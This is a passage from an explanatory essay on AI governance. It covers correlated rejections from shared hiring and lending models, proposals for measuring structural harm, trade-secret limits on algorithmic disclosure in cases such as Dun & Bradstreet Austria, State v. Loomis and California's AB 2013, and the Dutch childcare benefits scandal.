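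A law could require every employer to name the company that supplies its screening software. This would be cheap and would have revealed the shared system in the example of the ten employers. It might not be enough with language models, because models from different companies can reject the same applicants. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested models from ten companies by having them choose between pairs of invented applicants. Before the later stages of training, which make a model more useful and better behaved, all ten models rejected the same applicant 5.6% of the time. After those stages, the figure was 17.3%.

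Part of the increase is good news, because the later training made the models better at matching qualifications to jobs, and models that judge well will often agree. But the models also became less likely to choose older applicants, and the share of applicants rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on race, sex and age. The applicants were invented and the models were fairly small, so the rates in real hiring could be quite different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found somewhat more exclusion when firms all used models from one company than when they chose models at random. Using different suppliers therefore seems to reduce exclusion, but it does not make firms' decisions independent.

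### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan make a good objection to the example of the ten employers. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whatever software the employers use. Once one firm has hired its favourite candidate, the next hires the best of those who remain, even if both use the same ranking. The shared system leaves 30% of good applicants without a job only because the example assumes that each employer takes everyone above a fixed score and no one else. Raghavan does take the problem seriously, as he was one of the two researchers who proved that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall.

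The objection shows that monoculture may change who is unemployed without changing how many people are, but that can still matter. When firms use independent systems, a good candidate whom one firm misjudges has a fair chance at the next. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a group of different algorithms can together pick better candidates than a single algorithm of similar accuracy. They doubt that monoculture would keep the same people out of work year after year, because a decent algorithm would account for new experience or qualifications. But a person who cannot get a first job has less opportunity to gain either.

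The example also fits loans better than jobs. A bank can lend to nearly anyone who passes its threshold, whereas a firm has a set number of vacancies. If every bank used the model that misjudged Alice, no other borrower would have to take her place, and banks would make fewer loans.

Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm could make discrimination easier to find, because investigators have only one system to examine. The pymetrics study supports this point, since its researchers could follow applicants from one employer to another only because a single vendor had screened them all.

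### What would have to be measured

Once somebody can follow the same applicants across employers, the basic measure compares what happened with what independent decisions would have produced:

excess exclusion = share whom all *n* employers reject − (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)

where r₁ is the first employer's rejection rate, r₂ is the second's, and so on. For the good applicants in the example, the excess is almost exactly 30 percentage points with the shared system and zero with independent ones. Real applicants vary in ability, so a regulator would also have to find out how many of the people rejected everywhere could have done the job. It could ask employers to interview a random sample of them.

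In the United States, employers with at least 100 staff already report the make-up of their workforce every year, but the data are anonymous totals, so nobody can link one person's applications. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, or at least track how long people spend looking for work. They also suggest that lawmakers consider giving researchers a right of access like the one EU law provides for large online platforms. Where employers use different vendors, a regulator could send one set of test applications through all the tools and count how many applicants every tool rejects, much as Bone and colleagues did.

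Other structural harms need different measures. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest testing human oversight by planting known errors. If a bank slipped 100 plainly wrong refusals into the loan officer's queue and she caught ten, a regulator would learn far more from that result than from the bank's assurance that a person reviews every case. To track gradual disempowerment, economists could watch labour's share of national income and the share of government revenue that comes from taxing people's work. These indicators are crude and might not move clearly until people had lost a good deal of influence.

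All of this is still a form of transparency, because it requires organisations to give information to outsiders. But the information is about how decisions at many organisations combine, and rules that make each organisation open about its own decisions will not produce it.

### Young workers' jobs

Even when a structural harm is visible and measured, its cause may remain unclear. For example, governments publish figures on youth employment, so no AI company can keep it secret, but studies published in 2026 reach different conclusions about whether AI is reducing it.

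*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford University, August) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but detected no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

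These findings measure different things, so they do not strictly contradict one another, and a fall in hiring can take a while to show up in headcount. But even perfect figures from one country would leave the size of AI's effect open to argument. Suppose youth hiring falls by 12% in exposed occupations and by 9% in the rest. AI may have caused the difference of three percentage points, or something else, such as higher interest rates that hurt software companies, may have hit the exposed occupations harder. AI's effect could also be larger than the difference. If graduates who cannot find office jobs because of AI compete for work in shops, other young people will find it harder to get hired in occupations that AI barely touches.

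"Exposed" usually means that AI could do many of the tasks in a job, whether or not the employer uses it. A law requiring large employers to report when they introduced AI, and for which jobs, would therefore help researchers a good deal. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to invest less in human skills for tasks they think AI will soon take over. A firm that did this might hire fewer graduates without having introduced any AI, and the reports would miss that effect.

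Even if researchers agreed on how many jobs AI had eliminated, they would still not have identified a company that had done anything wrong. A safety regulator looking for someone to hold responsible would have no one to act against, but a finance ministry could still pay for training or cut taxes on hiring without blaming anybody.

### Whether AI safety is already broad enough

The complaint may rest on an exaggerated picture of AI safety research. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed AI safety papers by Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar. Only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with human extinction, and most were about engineering problems and cybersecurity. About two-thirds proposed or tested a practical way to reduce some risk.

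This is good evidence against the view that AI safety researchers care only about doomsday. It answers the argument about structural harm less well, because a paper on making an image classifier more reliable deals with the faults of one system. The review also stops at November 2023 and covers what researchers publish, which can differ a lot from what regulators act on.

Official reports have since become broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats "systemic risks", which arise from widespread use of AI across society and the economy, as one of three main categories alongside misuse and malfunctions. But governments have so far imposed few duties on companies to address these risks. SB 53 does not require a company to report that its model has contributed to a shift in the labour market, and no inspector checks whether different employers are all rejecting the same people.

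### What it costs to stretch the word "safety"

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace how the meaning of "safety" has broadened. Engineers have traditionally called a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, the word now also covers injustice, the erosion of democracy, emotional wellbeing and human extinction.

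Fearnley and Habli identify drawbacks to broadening the meaning of safety, but do not say whether it is good or bad overall. A field responsible for nearly every bad effect of software may do none of its work well, and its members may spend their time arguing about what belongs in it. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination at work. A vague term is also easier to abuse, since a company can present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. But a broader meaning requires developers to state which harms they have considered when they argue that a system is safe, and it may reveal how different risks interact.

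These drawbacks are a good reason to divide problems among several agencies rather than leave structural harm unmeasured. The experts who test whether a model can help someone build a weapon do not need to study hiring as well if a labour department has the staff and legal power to do it.

### Whether other laws would fit better

Discrimination, labour and competition law already deal with harms that many employers cause together, and the agencies that enforce these laws have decades of experience. Existing law is probably better suited to handling much structural harm than a new AI safety regime, though each of these areas has gaps.

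Discrimination law protects people who share a characteristic such as race, sex or age. The 300,000 people the shared system rejects may have nothing in common except that the system misjudged them. Even where race is involved, US agencies usually investigate one employer at a time. A 2025 presidential order has also made it uncertain how far the federal government will pursue practices that appear neutral but have unequal effects.

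Competition law might limit how many employers rely on one vendor. Regulators already forbid competing employers from agreeing on wages, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that rivals who use the same hiring software, perhaps trained on their combined data, may also be competing less for workers. But the usual measures of market concentration count companies, and the ten models that Bone and colleagues tested made many of the same decisions even though they came from ten different companies. A market could therefore look competitive while its products all rejected the same people.

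Legislators could fill these gaps by amending existing laws to let an employment regulator collect linked application records and a competition regulator test whether rival products make the same mistakes. The charge that *safety* law overlooks this kind of harm would then be much weaker.

### Whether catastrophe should come first

Some people would accept everything above and still give structural harm lower priority. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, while an unfair hiring system leaves its victims alive and able to try again. A safety agency with a small staff might reasonably spend its time preventing the pandemic.

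Kulveit and colleagues would reply that structural change could itself end in catastrophe. That reply is only as convincing as their scenario, and it doesn't address the harm to the rejected job applicants. Kasirzadeh makes the more practical argument that focusing on extinction can crowd out other useful research. She also argues, though nobody has tested this, that visible successes with present-day harms would make the public more willing to pay for work on distant ones.

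The better reply is probably that work on structural harm takes little away from work on catastrophes. Linking application records or planting errors in a loan officer's queue requires statisticians and auditors, whom an agency would not otherwise assign to biological weapons. The failures that make harm harder to correct also directly threaten work on catastrophes. An AI company whose staff have stopped reading their monitoring reports carefully will be slower to notice a dangerous model. Giving catastrophes priority is a sensible way to divide a fixed budget, but it does not justify spending nothing on structural harm.

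### How the language of safety can narrow the remedies

Other critics think bringing structural harm under "safety" would be a mistake for the opposite reason, because it would make the response too narrow. Brian Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, argues that treating these harms as safety problems turns political questions into administrative ones. Officials respond with standards, audits and reporting requirements, and nobody asks whether companies should be collecting so much data or why workers have so little power to object.

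Chen draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of US civil rights policy. The Truman administration promised to protect Black Americans from mob attacks by defending a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, this made violence by the state seem acceptable as long as it followed proper procedures. Reformers ended up modernising police forces, which later helped fill America's prisons.

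One historical parallel cannot show that AI policy will go the same way, and an audit can supply evidence to people who want larger changes. But the example of the ten employers illustrates Chen's worry. A safety audit could certify that their shared system is secure, meets its stated error rate and treats men and women alike, yet all ten would still reject the same 30% of good applicants.

Hedden and Raghavan mention two more ambitious proposals. One would make it illegal for a single company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending, and the other would have firms randomise some of their screening decisions. In the example, if each employer interviewed a randomly chosen tenth of applicants regardless of the shared system's decision, the chance of a good applicant failing all ten screenings would fall from 30% to about 10% (0.3 × 0.9¹⁰). Employers wouldn't need a more accurate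 system, but somebody would have to make them interview people their software had rejected.

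## Trade secrets

To find applicants whom every employer turns away, a regulator needs records from the vendors that screen them. A vendor may well reply that those records are trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Alice's bank could make the same claim about its model, its training data and perhaps its error rates.

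### The case for secrecy

The economic argument has four steps:

1. A good model is expensive to develop and cheap to copy.
2. If rivals copy it soon enough, the developer cannot recover what it spent.
3. A firm that expects this will invest less, and the public will get worse models.
4. Some mandatory disclosures would make copying possible.

Suppose Alice's bank could spend £10 million on a more accurate model that would earn it an extra £3 million a year for five years. If no other bank has the model, Alice's bank earns an extra £15 million and comes out £5 million ahead. If rivals copy the model after a year and compete away the advantage, the bank earns only £3 million extra and loses £7 million. A sensible bank that expected this would keep its old model and go on refusing people whom that model misjudges, possibly including Alice.

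Disclosure rules may also conflict with the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given regulators test data on its pesticides, and the Court decided that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for data that Monsanto submitted after the law made clear that it could be disclosed. A disclosure law can fail in court even if its purpose is good. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, although few people doubted that cigarettes were dangerous.

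Companies can also object that forced disclosure is compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and a company can raise this objection even if the required disclosure is true and contains no secret.

All these arguments are much stronger against publication than against limited disclosure. If a regulator reads about a model in confidence and keeps the files safe, rivals don't see the information and can't copy it.

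### Why the economic argument is weaker for decisions

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) accept that copying can discourage investment but think this justifies less secrecy than companies claim. When a government agency builds its own system, taxpayers have paid for the development. A company that builds a system to order for an agency can include the development cost in its price. The investment argument for secrecy applies mainly to systems that companies develop for the market.

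Trade secrecy normally has limits, because rivals may take a product apart to see how it works or invent the same thing themselves. But a rival cannot buy a sample of a bank's lending decisions to study, because each applicant sees only their own. The bank also has repayment records from its own lending that nobody else can get. Its secret may therefore have cost little to acquire and still last a very long time.

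In the example above, the bank recovers its £10 million after three years and four months. Secrecy beyond that point adds to its profits but isn't needed to cover the cost of the model. A bank that also had to pay for failed projects could reasonably ask for a longer period of secrecy.

Secrecy encourages useful innovation only if buyers can recognise a good product. Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision systems are often "credence goods", the economists' term for products whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using them. A lending model that refuses too many people may look excellent to the bank because few of its borrowers default, and secrecy would then protect the investment in a poor model.

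This argument is good for lending but less convincing for a company that sells a chatbot, since customers can try several chatbots and compare them, at least on tasks where they can check the answers. Cofone and Strandburg also accept that the commercial case for secrecy is strongest when a system makes few mistakes about any group, because such a system probably took substantial investment.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

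The leading European case on explanations and trade secrets is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it replied that trade secrecy protected anything further. The score it had shown her also suggested that her credit was very good, so the explanation she received contradicted the decision.

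An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. She went to court again, and an expert there recommended that she receive the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to each factor, and other people's scores from the surrounding year so that she could check her own. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

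The EU judges held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Someone given the whole calculation as a formula with forty terms might still not know which fact to challenge.

The judges said it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed, which does not reveal the model. The right to an explanation therefore threatens trade secrets less than Dun & Bradstreet suggested.

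A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the judges held that a country cannot decide the result in advance. Secrecy may limit the information CK receives, but it cannot justify withholding all of it.

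The judgment requires the weighing to be proportionate but gives little guidance on how to do it. In CK's case, a judge could withhold the exact weights used in the calculation, tell her which facts counted against her, and privately check that this account matched the calculation. The check matters because the agency's first account apparently did not match it.

The weakness of this approach is that it required so much persistence from CK. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the EU judgment, and most people would have given up and tried another phone company. The judgment will protect many more people if data protection authorities demand to see claimed trade secrets on their own initiative.

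### Six years in prison and a secret score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the workings of a risk score used in criminal sentencing stay secret. The score was COMPAS, which ProPublica investigated the same year. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him as high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

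The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process.

The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts behind the score, which came from public records and his own answers. It also ruled that a score must not determine a sentence, and that future reports must warn judges about the scores' limits. The warnings had to mention the company's refusal to disclose its method and studies suggesting that such scores might overrate the risk from minority offenders.

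Loomis's right to check the facts would have helped him if COMPAS had the wrong criminal record for him, but not if it gave too much weight to a correct fact, such as his age when police first arrested him. The warnings give a judge a reason to distrust the score, but no way to tell whether it is too high or too low for a particular defendant.

The two cases rested on different law, because CK had a specific right to information about automated decisions and Loomis relied on a general constitutional guarantee. Loomis's trial judge also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Still, *Dun & Bradstreet* requires a company to disclose its trade secret to an authority or a court, whereas the Wisconsin court approved the use of a score whose method it had not seen.

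Two months before the Wisconsin ruling, ProPublica published figures showing how often COMPAS scores were wrong and about whom, even though it did not have the scoring method either.

### Error rates before algorithms

Cofone and Strandburg would require companies to disclose that kind of information first. They start from economists' principal-agent problem, in which one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal), who cannot easily see how well the agent is doing. A government agency clearly acts for the public. Cofone and Strandburg argue that private lenders, employers and landlords do too in some respects, because the law makes them carry out public aims such as avoiding discrimination.

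The proposal relies only on the claim that the public has a legitimate interest in how banks make these decisions and cannot see for itself, which is hard to dispute. One could object to the word "agent" because a bank works for its shareholders, but the proposal doesn't depend much on that word.

A bank in this position may spend too little on accuracy. It may also concentrate on avoiding the mistakes that somebody will notice, which for a lender are the loans that default. Secrecy hides both kinds of neglect, and outsiders cannot tell from a claim of trade secrecy whether the company is protecting an invention or hiding poor work.

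Cofone and Strandburg therefore want disclosure to proceed in stages:

1. The bank discloses how many people it approves in each group, how often it is wrong in each direction, and how it calculated these figures.
2. If the figures are markedly lopsided, a rebuttable presumption arises. The regulator assumes that the bank should disclose more unless it can justify the pattern.
3. The bank offers its justification, for example that it has little data on one group and that collecting more would be very expensive.
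4. If the justification fails, the bank discloses more, such as the sources of its data, what the model predicts and parts of its code. The most sensitive details can go to an auditor, an agency or a court in confidence.

Suppose Alice's bank receives 1,000 loan applications from men and 1,000 from women. In each group, 800 applicants would repay and 200 would default.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
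| Applicants approved | 840 | 720 |
| Wrongful refusals (of 800 who would repay) | 40 (5%) | 100 (12.5%) |
| Wrongful approvals (of 200 who would default) | 80 (40%) | 20 (10%) |
| Total mistakes | 120 | 120 |

The bank makes the same number of mistakes about men and women, so its overall error rate of 12% looks fair. But most of its mistakes about men are in their favour, while most of its mistakes about women are against them. Under the proposal, the bank would have to justify this difference. It could not say that women are less likely to repay, because in this example they are not. If it had no better answer, an auditor might examine the model and find, for example, that it treats a career break as a sign of risk.

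A rival could not use these figures to rebuild the model, but it would learn that the bank turns away many women who would repay, and it could offer them loans. The bank might lose business, but more women would get credit, and the law has little reason to prevent that. Figures for each district or type of loan could reveal more about the bank's strategy, so it might make sense to publish only the broad totals and give the rest to the regulator.

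Making one kind of mistake more often than the other can be justified. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of criminal trials, where most people would rather free ten guilty defendants than convict an innocent one. They also suggest that lenders should perhaps take more risks with student loans, because a person's education benefits others too. Too few refusals can also be a bad sign, as when lenders took too many risks before the subprime mortgage crisis.

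The main difficulty is that the presumption could apply to almost everyone. If two groups repay at different rates, even a score that corresponds to the same chance of repayment in both will usually have different error rates for them, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. Many careful lenders would then have to justify themselves.

Cofone and Strandburg treat an imbalance as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of discrimination, which makes the presumption more tolerable. But a regulator would still have to decide how large an imbalance must be, and how many decisions it must cover, before the presumption applies. Otherwise small lenders would often have to explain imbalances that arose by chance.

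### When nobody knows who would have repaid

The table includes figures that no real bank would have. The bank knows that 80 of the men and 20 of the women it approved defaulted, but not how many of the 160 men and 280 women it refused would have repaid. Based on its records, the number of women it wrongly refused could be anything from 0 to 280.

Cofone and Strandburg offer three replies to the problem of unknown outcomes. One is that a company that can't produce error rates for an important system has already failed a minimum standard. This is a fair criticism of a company that never tried to measure them, but it doesn't help tell a careless lender from a careful one, since neither has the full figures.

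A regulator can compare approval rates without knowing who would have repaid, but this comparison can miss wrongful refusals. In the example, the bank approves 72% of women and 84% of men, an impact ratio of 0.86. A regulator who treats only ratios below 0.8 as a warning would see no reason to investigate, even though the bank wrongly refuses women two and a half times as often as men.

Default rates among borrowers are a better clue. About 9.5% of the men who got loans defaulted (80 of 840), compared with 2.8% of the women (20 of 720). Coots and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern on the US lending platform where loans to women earned more. If the women a bank accepts are much less likely to default than the men, the bank is probably holding women to a higher standard. This is not certain, because one group's borrowers can be safer on average even when the bank uses the same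 cut-off for everyone.

The most promising reply is that a duty to disclose error rates would make companies collect the missing information, but the law would have to specify how they collect it. Otherwise, the bank could calculate its error rate only from past borrowers, leaving out the applicants it refused.

Suppose the bank also had to lend to a random tenth of the people it would normally refuse. On average, it would lend to 28 of these women, of whom 10 would repay, and 16 of these men, of whom 4 would repay. Multiplying by ten gives the correct number of refused applicants who would have repaid, 100 women and 40 men. Samples this small would often be misleading, so a real bank would need many more applications.

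The experiment would also produce about 30 defaults. Borrowers would bear some of the cost, since people who can't repay a loan may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. A regulator could reduce the harm by keeping these loans small and excluding the applicants most likely to default, but the bank would then learn nothing about the people it excluded.

### Who checks the figures

A bank that wanted to avoid the presumption could choose convenient definitions, such as counting a loan as a default only after 90 days without a payment instead of 30, or following borrowers for one year instead of five. Cofone and Strandburg would have companies disclose their methods along with the results, which would help experts spot such choices. Setting the definitions in law would be safer. The law should also specify which outcome companies measure. Otherwise, a company like the maker of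 the biased health score could report its errors in predicting costs instead of illness.

Auditors could check the figures without seeing the model, but an auditor whom the bank chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Cofone and Strandburg recognise that any intermediary may serve its own interests, and advise lawmakers to consider how auditors are funded. A regulator could assign the auditor, charge the bank and recheck a few audits itself.

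Outside mortgages, American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race or sex. Unless the law let them ask, they would have to estimate these from names and addresses, which adds errors.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has no such stages. It requires every developer of generative AI to publish a summary of its training data, covering the same kinds of information whether or not anything suggests a problem. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) counts 12 categories, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information. The law also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's model, and it has no exemption for trade secrets.

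xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argues that the law takes its property, compels it to speak and is too vague. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a "roadmap".

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he agreed xAI was entitled to sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. He also accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that he found xAI's description of its own datasets too general. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California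 AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection to "generalizations and hypotheticals".

Bernal refused to block the law but also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). A possibility of winning is not enough to block a law at this stage, but xAI could still win with better evidence.

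That evidence would have to be specific. If xAI had found an unusually good source of engineering problems, naming it could show rivals where to look, but disclosing that it trained on public websites would reveal almost nothing. xAI separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging xAI's employees to steal confidential information, including source code, which AB 2013 does not require anyone to publish. A judge dismissed that case for the second time in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

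The Monsanto decision may help California, because a company that releases a model after a disclosure law passes knows the terms. But AB 2013 also covers models released since 2022, and xAI launched its chatbot, Grok, in 2023, a year before the law passed. xAI's claim looks stronger for its early models than for its recent ones.

Whether AB 2013 unlawfully compels speech depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, argues in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed standard when a law requires accurate information about a commercial product. It thinks AB 2013 would meet that standard because the law informs users and does not seem to burden xAI unduly.

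The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has not always sided with the state on disclosure. In 2024 it ruled against parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they handle content such as hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court more recently let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The court could divide AB 2013 similarly, upholding some of the 12 categories and blocking others.

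On 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California can enforce the law for now.

*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, says OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply. The companies may think the law doesn't require them to disclose anything a rival could use, or they may expect to satisfy it with vague summaries. Popular AI points out that an illustrator might learn from a summary where and when xAI got a dataset, but xAI wouldn't have to disclose whether her drawings are in it.

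### What SB 53 lets companies remove

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, allows a developer to redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

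These conditions are useful because readers can see that something is missing and an investigator can later ask for it. But the developer decides which redactions are necessary, and it does not have to send the state the unredacted version. Officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets before passing incident reports to the legislature or other agencies, and the state's annual summary of incidents must not compromise trade secrets.

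Suppose a developer published this promise: "We will not release a model that scores above [redacted] on [redacted] unless we have applied [redacted]." The developer might sincerely believe that publishing the redacted words would reveal how it tests its models. But outsiders would need those words to check whether it had kept the promise, as the Midas Project tried to do with OpenAI's framework.

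A redaction rule therefore needs to identify some information that companies can't withhold, whatever secrecy claim they make. For a frontier developer, this should include the level of danger at which it must add safeguards, whether a model has reached that level, and whether the developer then did what it promised. For a lender, it should include approval rates and error rates by group. A developer could still withhold the details of a test or a security measure, as long as readers could tell what it had promised to achieve.

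For everything else, the company should have to defend each redaction separately. It could state what the passage contains, how a rival would use it and what the company has done to keep it secret. Bernal's response to xAI suggests that broad statements about competition in the AI industry should not be enough. When a company removes a passage, it should replace it with as informative a summary as it can, because it can rarely justify saying nothing, even about a valid secret.

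Someone outside the company must also be able to read the full text and overrule the company's redactions. Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, a company that wants to withhold information from someone like CK has to show it to an authority or a court. California could require developers to file unredacted copies with a state office, which would check a random sample and publish anything the developers had removed without good reason.

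The penalty would have to reflect how rarely the office checked. If it reviewed a share *p* of redactions and fined a company *F* for each improper one, a company that cared only about money would still cheat whenever it gained more than

p × F

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If the state checked one redaction in ten, the expected fine for an improper redaction would be at most $100,000, which a large developer would hardly notice. The state would need to check more redactions or raise the fine for improper ones.

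Redactions should also expire. Details of how a company trained a model may be valuable for a year or two and nearly worthless after five, when rivals have moved on to other methods. The law could require publication after two years unless the company showed that the information was still valuable. Researchers could then learn from old models, though too late to help anyone those models had harmed.

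Companies' one fair complaint would be that a state office holding every developer's secrets might leak them. California could reduce this risk by having its reviewers read the most valuable material on company premises and take away only their conclusions.

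## Secrecy for fraud control, security and defence

If a state office leaked a developer's trade secrets, the developer would lose money, but other leaks could do worse damage. A welfare office may fear that fraudsters will learn how to avoid its checks. A software company may fear that criminals will exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it, and an army may fear that its enemy will learn how it chooses targets. None of these fears is about profit, so the arguments about copying and investment do not apply to them.

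### When knowing the rules helps people cheat

Suppose Alice's bank noticed that people who apply before noon repay more often, and gave them extra points. If the bank disclosed this, everyone would apply in the morning, and the time of day would no longer help it predict who will repay. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) describes harmful "gaming" as behaviour that makes a clue less informative about what the decision-maker wants to know.

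A clue is easy to game if it is easy to fake and only loosely connected to what the decision-maker is judging. For example, a loan applicant can easily change the time of an application, which has little to do with whether they will repay. Income is harder to game because the bank can check it against payslips, and a higher income makes repayment easier. If Alice pays off some debt because the bank discloses that debt counts against her, she also becomes a safer borrower.

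Someone who does not deserve a favourable decision gains by faking a clue only if

p × V > c

where V is what the decision is worth, p is the chance that the trick works and c is its cost, including the risk of punishment. If a benefit is worth €5,000 and a trick works half the time, the trick pays as long as it costs less than €2,500. Applying before noon costs nothing, while moving house to get a better postcode probably costs too much. A model that combines many facts also lowers p, since a cheat may have to change several of them together without knowing how they interact.

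Some information is therefore safe to disclose in most cases. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a parole score that predicts whether a prisoner will be rearrested, although the parole board cares about violent crime. A prisoner who learns this cannot change what the score predicts, but can object to it. It is also safe to disclose that a model uses characteristics people cannot change. If a model scores tall applicants higher for a job stocking shelves, a short applicant can object that the lower shelves need stocking too. Canadian banks disclose which factors affect mortgage decisions without giving the exact weights, and Cofone and Strandburg see no sign that applicants game them.

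Fraud control is harder to make transparent because inspectors cannot look everywhere. A driver who knows where the police have set up a checkpoint can take another road. If the police treat last-minute plane tickets bought with cash as a sign of drug smuggling, a smuggler can book two weeks ahead with a card, unless the smuggling depends on late bookings. Keeping details like these secret can be reasonable. An agency can also select some cases at random, which a cheat cannot avoid by knowing the rules. Random checks would also show how much fraud the other rules miss.

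Agencies have reasons to exaggerate the danger that disclosure will help people game their models. Weak clues are the easiest to game, so an agency with a poor model risks the most gaming, and also the most embarrassment, if it discloses how the model works. In NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, Strandburg recalls suspecting that people sometimes used the gaming argument "as an excuse" to avoid other debates about secrecy.

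Cofone and Strandburg mostly consider people who act alone, but organised fraudsters can submit many applications and compare the results. This makes gaming more likely than their analysis suggests. It also makes secrecy less useful, because organised fraudsters may work out the rules by trial and error, while an honest family that applies once cannot.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and reclaims any excess later. In 2013 journalists revealed a fraud in which gangs had briefly registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to claim benefits. That year the tax authorities began using a model that scored childcare claims for the risk of errors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model's inputs included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and it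 gave non-citizens higher risk scores.

The authorities suspended payments to families with high scores, and the officials who investigated them could not see what had produced the scores. Officials asked parents for more evidence but often refused to say what was missing. They could reclaim everything a family had received because of a single missing signature. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, which barred the parent from repaying in instalments, and some families lost their homes.

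Parents could not use their own records to find out what had gone wrong either. When some of them obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out much of the text.

Fear that people would game the system cannot justify this secrecy. A cheat cannot easily change nationality, so nobody could have exploited the fact that nationality counted, and publishing that fact would have exposed the discrimination immediately. If officials had told parents which signature was missing, honest parents could have supplied it. A dishonest parent might have forged it, but an official could have checked with the childcare provider.

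Some of the people who raised the alarm dealt with many families. Dutch News (2019) reports that a daycare centre in Almere realised that half its parents had lost their subsidy, and that almost all of these had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven had noticed a tax official keeping records on parents with dual nationality. Both reported their concerns to the data protection authority, and the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws publicised the investigation. The daycare centre had something close to outcome data, which no parent could have found in a single file, even an unredacted one.

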